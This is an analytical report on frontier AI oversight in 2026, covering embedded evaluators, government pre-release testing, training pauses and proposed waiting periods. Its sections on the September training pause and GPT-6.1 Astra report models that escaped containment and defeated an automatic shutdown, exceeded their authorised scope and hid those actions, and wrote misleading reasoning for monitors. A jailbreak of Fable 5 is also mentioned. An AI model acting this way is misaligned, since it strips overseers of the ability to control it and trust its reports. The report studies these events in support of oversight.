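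OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. It will assess whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether hard tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, especially anything the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs.

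| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risk assessment across the company | Internal tools and systems, close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
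| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal signals | Publishes findings as the work progresses |

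METR can follow a problem from one team to another at Anthropic, whereas an assessor at OpenAI that notices something outside its task has to ask for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It is taking no payment for the pilot.

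Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

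The restriction on conversations is probably the most serious one, because a colleague can mention something an evaluator wouldn't have known to look for in documents. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo found independent proof, for example in the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not report what the engineer had said. Employees outside the approved group may also be reluctant to contact Apollo after October's dismissals.

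Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He is least convinced by Goodfire's part, which looks to him like contract work because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Redactions and delays

Both companies can remove confidential material from a report, but the evaluator can tell readers when they have done so. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 contract that treated its own terms as confidential.

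Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders have no other source of information about those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise disagreements with the committee directly. If the directors act on the findings, reporting to the committee could influence a release more than a public report would.

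Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI's principles for assessors also included a period for the company to respond and fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this, since publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. But even if the delay is only a few weeks, a newer model can now go on sale before it ends. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and runs for six weeks, so customers will probably have moved on to another model by the time they read its report. Findings about OpenAI's testing methods should stay useful for longer than findings about one model's behaviour.

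Redaction has already limited one major report. On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

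The same access also let METR correct the public record. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of the company's research. METR read the private version as well. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

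The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public wording was defensible, but it made the result sound more comfortable than Anthropic's staff believed it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for that disagreement.

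Because readers couldn't check most of the evidence, they had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and some critics don't think METR is independent enough for that. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would prohibit such relationships, and that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

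Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banks is misleading here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But he wrote in September, before METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. An evaluator that raises such doubts publicly is a useful but weak check. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria would be more convincing if they also guaranteed evaluators access for a fixed term that Anthropic could not cut short.

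### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Unlike private evaluators, government testers have access to classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Until 2026, they otherwise worked much as private evaluators did, by agreement with the companies.

The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. Before a release, the institute may test a model's dangerous abilities, mainly in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also attacks the safeguards, as it did in the months before GPT-5's release. More recently it has begun testing how models behave, including in the alignment tests in which Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being evaluated. It has also begun measuring how easily a monitor could catch a misbehaving agent. The institute reports problems to the developer, which decides what to do about them.

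This range is wider than most private evaluators can manage, and UK AISI can compare models from competing companies using the same tests. Its main weakness is that it depends on companies to invite it. A company that disliked the results could offer less access next time, so the institute has a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

The American equivalent began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its name as of June 2026. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as Claude's safeguards.

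CAISI's discovery of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent showed that voluntary testing can work well when a company cooperates. By April 2026, however, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* was criticising how governments tested new models. That month, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. The White House, which had largely left AI companies alone, began working on a stronger system.

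### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, it asked companies to voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release. Trump had recently backed away from an earlier version. The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies, AI companies and operators of services such as power grids and hospitals to find and fix security flaws.

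The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the government decides which models it asks to access before release. National security agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to anyone else. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

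The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model that is unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking could fall outside the process, as could one that misbehaves without being especially skilled.

The federation mainly objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. The federation also wants the criteria for trusted partners to be published, because a company can't show that it meets criteria it can't read. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but its staff could work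 alongside the agency's testers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

About ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. It probably had little choice, because an AI company doesn't normally know its users' nationalities and could not have checked them all overnight.

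The public evidence does not establish what prompted the directive, but the most likely cause is the jailbreak that preceded Fable's 19 days out of service. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* mentions research on Fable and links it to Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of this research and found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis.

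Stamos's argument is strong if the jailbreak produced only what people could get elsewhere, but weaker if it could unlock the rest of the model's abilities, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added classifiers that restrict its hacking skills. The government may have been reacting to what the jailbreak could lead to rather than what researchers had already done with it. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether officials had considered that risk.

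The directive also hurt people it was supposed to protect. The NSA lost access to Mythos while testing it, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone*, and a legal software start-up sued the government, claiming that losing Fable had done its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

By 26 June, Fable had been offline for two weeks, so a 19-day outage would have ended around 1 July. At least some testers had access to Mythos 5 again in July, when UK AISI ran the cyber test in which the model contacted a real developer. UK AISI, a foreign government body, was therefore using a model that foreign nationals had been barred from using a few weeks earlier.

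### The restriction of GPT-5.6 Sol

At the end of June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

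OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. Officials reportedly approved them one at a time. The company judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at attacking, and that it did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. It said publicly that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default.

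The government cleared the model for wider release by 9 July, within two weeks of the restricted launch. It was unclear at the time how officials made that decision. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to a TechCrunch article of that date on the lack of transparency in the approvals of both Sol and Fable. In June, officials were approving customers before they had finished writing the framework that the executive order called for.

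OpenAI had shown its model to officials in advance and got a short, limited preview, while Anthropic launched first and had to withdraw. Cooperation may explain the difference, but politics may too. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after it raised ethical objections to some military uses of AI, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, with no law or process behind it.

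### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the beginning of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. The government had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare.

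Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and lists some things the public could not find out, including which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it bans companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban could have ended UK AISI's early access, but that access seems to have continued, since the institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released that model in November.

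"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June. A company that wanted to sell its model needed the government's agreement, even though the order called participation voluntary, and OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products. Tech Brew reports that Meta also came under pressure to submit its models. It is less clear how well the term fits the later framework, because companies may have been able to decline and the terms were not public.

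Calling the informal system licensing is too generous in one respect. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, receive a written decision and appeal against a refusal. The developers of Fable and Sol had no comparable public procedure. A formal licensing law could therefore give companies more protection than the informal system, even though it would give the government more explicit power.

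### Should a public body be able to block a release?

OpenAI objected in June to officials choosing its customers, but it does not oppose government testing. In early June, it had proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI had not finished its evaluation by a deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

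If five developers each submitted a model every six weeks, and each evaluation occupied one team for 30 days, CAISI would need about four teams to keep up. With two, it could finish about 2.8 evaluations every six weeks, and more than two in five models would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Congress could therefore weaken the law substantially just by underfunding the agency, and developers could weaken it unintentionally by releasing models more often.

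Removing the deadline would create a backlog instead. With two teams and the same flow of models, nine or ten would be waiting after six months, including updates that were safer than their predecessors. A compromise would let a developer release a model whose review was unfinished to vetted users only, and would give the agency one short extension if it explained in writing what it still needed to test. Companies already use staged releases, so the limited release would not require a new kind of launch.

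A more basic difficulty, according to Khan, is that nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the dangers the plan covers, such as loss of control over a model. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it tests. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws before the federal tests were ready, nothing would replace California's requirements in the meantime.

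Eight days after OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic proposed a much stronger plan, similar to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It would let the government block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release. The argument for this power is that companies have a conflict of interest, while a public body has no sales to lose and can consider all the damage from a disaster. If an evaluator can only publish its findings, the companies still decide whether to release the model.

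Officials have their own biases, though, and might delay releases too much. The public would blame them for a disaster they had allowed, but few people would notice the benefits of a model they had held back. Delays also harm security, as the NSA found when it lost Mythos. A domestic block doesn't affect foreign models that anyone can download, so its value depends on how far ahead of them the blocked model is.

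The events of June, often the first argument against giving the government this power, are better evidence against using it without published rules. The directive against Anthropic came from an administration in open conflict with the company, and outsiders had no reasons or test results to examine. A law could limit blocking to named dangers, require the agency to publish its reasons with narrow redactions, and let a court review them quickly. Under those conditions, the case for a power to block is stronger than the case for a test that companies can wait out. Its strength would still depend on building a tester with enough staff and reliable methods, which Khan's reading suggests would take years.

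## Release schedules and the time that review needs

A government tester with too few staff would have to let some models through unexamined or build up a backlog. Companies' own reviewers have the same problem. According to Little's law, a formula from queueing theory, the average number of models in review over a long enough period equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the length of a review. If a company releases four models in seven weeks (49 days) and reviews each for 30 days, it has an average of 4 ÷ 49 × 30, or about 2.4, in review.

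OpenAI released models at about this rate in the autumn of 2026, with six GPT-6 models in the 76 days from 3 September to 17 November. If each review had taken 30 days, an average of about 2.4 would again have been under way at a time. OpenAI also had to test GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released, and including that model raises the average to about 2.8.

Models also arrive close together, so their reviews can overlap. If each of the seven reviews had lasted 30 days and ended with the model's launch or cancellation, five would have been under way at once from 30 August to 3 September. The real reviews may have been shorter, and reviews of related models can share some of the work.

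Suppose the company has enough staff for two 30-day reviews at a time. In seven weeks they finish about 3.3 reviews while four models arrive, so the backlog grows until the company cuts each review to less than 25 days. Staff who can keep up on average still need some spare time. If models arrived at random and a single team spent exactly 30 days on each, the average model would wait 60 days for its review to begin if the team was busy 80% of the time, and 15 days if it was busy 50% of the time. Companies plan their releases, so real waits should be shorter, but a team that is always fully occupied has no time to deal with a surprise such as a failed test.

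The amount of review work is probably growing. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, either reviews have to happen more often or each one has to cover a bigger change.

When staff cannot keep up, the easiest thing to cut is the depth of the review. Reviewers can run the automated tests and skip the expert studies, or run fewer scenarios and miss the smaller regressions. Outsiders may not notice, since the system card can still include a result for every risk. The review can also become less independent. An outside tester needs time to set up and to argue with the company about the results, so a two-week review may have room only for the company's own staff. In the worst case, the engineers who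 built a safeguard also judge whether it works. To avoid these cuts, the company has to delay the launch, which customers and investors notice immediately.

A company can also add reviewers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Extra people help most with work that divides easily, such as labelling examples or tightening access to systems, and less with the final tests, which cannot start until the model is finished.

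### Complaints about short tests before 2026

Staff were complaining about rushed tests well before new models began arriving weeks apart. In May 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for dangerous abilities before a launch date the company had already set. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

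Days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic had trial results suggesting that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. According to Time magazine, Anthropic held the model back for ten days while the staff checked.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. METR, which also tested o3, wrote that its testing was relatively short and used simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Former OpenAI staff also complained that the company tested checkpoints instead of the final model.

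OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it released, and that automated tests had sped up the work. Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

GPT-4's six months of testing is not a fair standard for every later model, because GPT-4 had no close predecessor and testers had to invent many of their methods. The two-month discovery is stronger evidence that testing needs time. Suppose a fault takes testers two months to find on average, with the same chance of being found each day. A week of testing then has an 11% chance of finding it, a month 39%, and six months 95%. Automation can shorten these times, but mainly for faults that somebody has already thought to test for.

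### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The company also expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged.

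The immediate cause of OpenAI's pause was the escape of an internal research model from its restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI planned to restart after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned a new one with better alignment.

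This was the second pause in a few weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) had reported the first on 18 August. Fortune reported at the beginning of September that, after the earlier incident, OpenAI brought in monitoring tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and stop the activity automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. During the September escape, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

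In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) describes the earlier upgrades as insufficient. That seems right, and the failed shutdown suggests that OpenAI resumed training before it had properly tested the automatic shutdown. A two-week pause is long enough to install one, but perhaps not to find all the ways it can fail.

A training pause has little immediate effect on sales, because companies can still release models that have finished training. GPT-6.1 Sol went on the market four days later. The pause affects sales months afterwards, when the next models are late. The halt to evaluations may have affected the release schedule sooner, because reviewers need many of the same tests before they can approve a release.

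### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after the pause, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October and was meant to power ChatGPT and Codex. Gangwar reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported the actions it had taken. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions.

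Exceeding instructions and concealing it is worse than either fault alone. A user can undo the damage if the agent reports what it did, but may never learn of the damage if the agent leaves the action out of its report. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of tasks and conceals 10% of those oversteps. One task in 500 then contains a hidden overstep. If both rates double, one task in 125 does, which is four times as many.

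Beaumont called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, while other reports called it a cancellation. Cancellation fits better, because the next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was a different model. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after the announcement, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship than they would have if GPT-6.1 Astra had launched in October.

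The test results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that OpenAI had made progress on the problem of scope but not on honest reporting. OpenAI released the model despite its higher rate of blocker deception. Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than hiding an unauthorised action, so the two decisions may well be consistent. To check this, an outsider would need to know the pass mark for each test and whether it was the same in September and November.

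Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but objects to a private company making that decision. The case supports both points. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests, and as far as the public could tell, nothing outside the company would have stopped the launch.

### Three separate holds at Anthropic

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive described several delays in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Press accounts have tended to merge them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) begins by describing one six-week pause that covers both the public release and employees' use of the latest model. But the passages it quotes, together with one quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,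 2026), describe three decisions about different stages of a model's life cycle.

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
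| Full internal deployment of a frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work went on |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model has no users at that stage, so weak misuse classifiers are no reason to delay it. Weak security is a reason, because training produces a model worth stealing. The pause in general release affects customers directly, but they may not notice the pretraining delay until well into 2027. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

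Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Amodei wrote that the release pause had delayed some launches but did not name the models, so Mythos 5.2 may have been one of them. Since he said the pause would last until Anthropic could improve its classifiers, other models were probably still on hold at the end of November.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. METR's team inside Anthropic is better placed than most people to check, because it could see whether the company had planned to start earlier.

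Even a genuine delay may not slow progress much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and says it is probably a little too low. The delay could still be worthwhile because it gives security engineers six more weeks to protect the weights before there is a new model to steal.

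### Why companies hurry

A new model earns money from the day it goes on sale, and a late one gives customers time to try a competitor's. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that leads by three months would lose nearly half of its lead.

Investors add to the pressure, though they may tolerate some delays. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record. On the day of Amodei's essay, its shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, Ortutay reports, so the news of a delay to pretraining evidently did not cause shareholders to panic. But share prices move for many reasons, and a delay to pretraining does not reduce sales for months. Halting sales of an existing product would be a harder test of shareholders' support.

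Foreign competition makes a long delay harder to justify. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so customers can run the models themselves and nobody can withdraw them. An American company that waits too long may lose customers to a model with fewer safeguards. Waiting also adds less safety, because attackers will soon be able to download a similar model. But a six-month lead leaves room for a delay of a few weeks, during which defenders could use the new model to fix flaws that attackers would later exploit.

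Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's former commitment to pause had a similar exception.

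The reasoning behind these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another model. Honest users would still face its false refusals. This reasoning holds only if the other model is equally capable and equally easy to use. Under these clauses, one company's weaker safeguards could also become the next company's reason to weaken its own. Open-weight releases are a particular problem because they cannot be undone, so a company could cite one indefinitely. OpenAI's most useful condition is that it must acknowledge any adjustment publicly, because outsiders can then examine whether the comparison is fair.

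Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a race to the top, one company adopts a good practice, recruits prefer to work there, and other companies copy it to attract staff. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he believes that even the best company's safety is inadequate. Events in the autumn gave some support to both views, as embedded evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI in about a month while the companies continued to release new models.

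### Models that stay inside the company

Some employees think waiting a few more weeks would not be enough. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Researchers also told Axios they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

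Anonymous interviews cannot show how common these views are, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. However, the sources describe problems that the companies have acknowledged. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. UK AISI and OpenAI have measured a less serious form of this loss of monitorability. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

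Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from one large group of attackers, the customers who would misuse it, but the model can still misbehave and outsiders can still steal it. Unreleased models caused the Hugging Face incident, and the model that escaped in September was also internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic's restriction on its own staff's use of a frontier model follows the same reasoning.

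A model can also do more to speed up the development of its successors when the company uses it internally than when a customer does, because it works with the company's code, data and computers. Outsiders learn less about an internal model, because system cards and the EU's Model Reports usually appear only when a company releases a model. If companies respond to danger by releasing less, the most capable models could be the least examined.

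Some of the benefits can reach the public without a release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. One idea in Mills' report is that companies could keep frontier intelligence in-house and offer outsiders access through products for particular fields. This would leave fewer routes for misuse, but the companies would need the strongest possible controls on their own use.

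### When speed helps and when waiting does

The best argument for an early release is that real use reveals faults that tests miss. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will probably not show up in a few thousand tests, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service with a million daily sessions. OpenAI discovered the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update through real use.

Delaying a release also harms people, though they are harder to identify. A hospital that waits a month for a better model goes without its help for that month, and a software company that waits takes longer to find security flaws in its products. Most of OpenAI's customers had to wait like this while access to GPT-5.6 Sol was restricted. If a new model is safer than the one it replaces, a delay also keeps people using the less safe model for longer.

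Tests are getting faster. Suppose that 18 days of a 30-day review consist of automated tests and the other 12 consist of expert work and trials on real traffic. If the automated tests become ten times as fast, the review takes 13.8 days, and a company that releases four models every seven weeks has on average 1.1 in review at a time instead of 2.4. Even instantaneous automated tests would leave the other 12 days, so a company that wants a still shorter review has to cut into the expert work or the trials.

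The argument from real use depends on being able to reverse the damage. When the damage cannot be reversed, the first example that users discover could be the disaster that the review was supposed to prevent. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update, and although some users had received bad advice in the meantime, most had a chance to reconsider it. But nobody can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon once an attacker has copied them, and an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers may do its damage within minutes.

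A staged release gives a company some of both advantages, but a small group of users cannot find every problem. If trusted users ran 10,000 sessions, they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. They are also less likely than the public to attempt serious misuse, so two weeks without reported problems is better evidence about a model's ordinary mistakes than about its resistance to attackers.

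A delay does not by itself make a model safer. If staff spend six weeks working on the next model, the first remains as dangerous as before. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delays were better designed, because both companies tied the restart to improvements and not only to a date. The risk is that each company judges whether it has met its own condition while rivals are catching up.

It makes sense to release a change quickly when the company could soon detect and reverse its worst effects, as with a new writing style, and to wait when a mistake would be permanent. This is more complicated than giving every model the same review, but it would direct scarce expert time to the flagship models and new tools that need it most, and let companies release a cheaper version of a well-understood model quickly.

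### A compulsory waiting period

Amodei wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

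This measure provides time to study a finished model before it can influence the next one. In the meantime, the company's researchers would continue to work with the previous model. As described, the measure would not by itself stop a company from selling the new model to the public on the first day.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a shorter version as an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models' capabilities.

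A rule that made all companies wait equally long before a release would remove much of the penalty for caution, because a company that waited would keep roughly the same position among its rivals. Companies that already intend to wait have an obvious interest in such a rule, and customers and the public would no longer have to rely on companies' intentions.

Critics doubt that a 60-day wait would achieve much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost everything. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Research slows only a little because the best model the company can still use is only slightly weaker than the one it has to leave unused. The delay still exceeds the waiting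 period, presumably because the lost progress accumulates over successive models.

Amodei had argued in September that slowing AI by an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, slowing AI by a year would require waiting about 174 days for each model. The real figure would probably be higher, because each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case.

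Lifland is more favourable, calling the waiting period promising, but he wants a longer one. He estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He estimates that Anthropic's 14 days would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. His estimates agree fairly well with Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both sets come from the same group's model.

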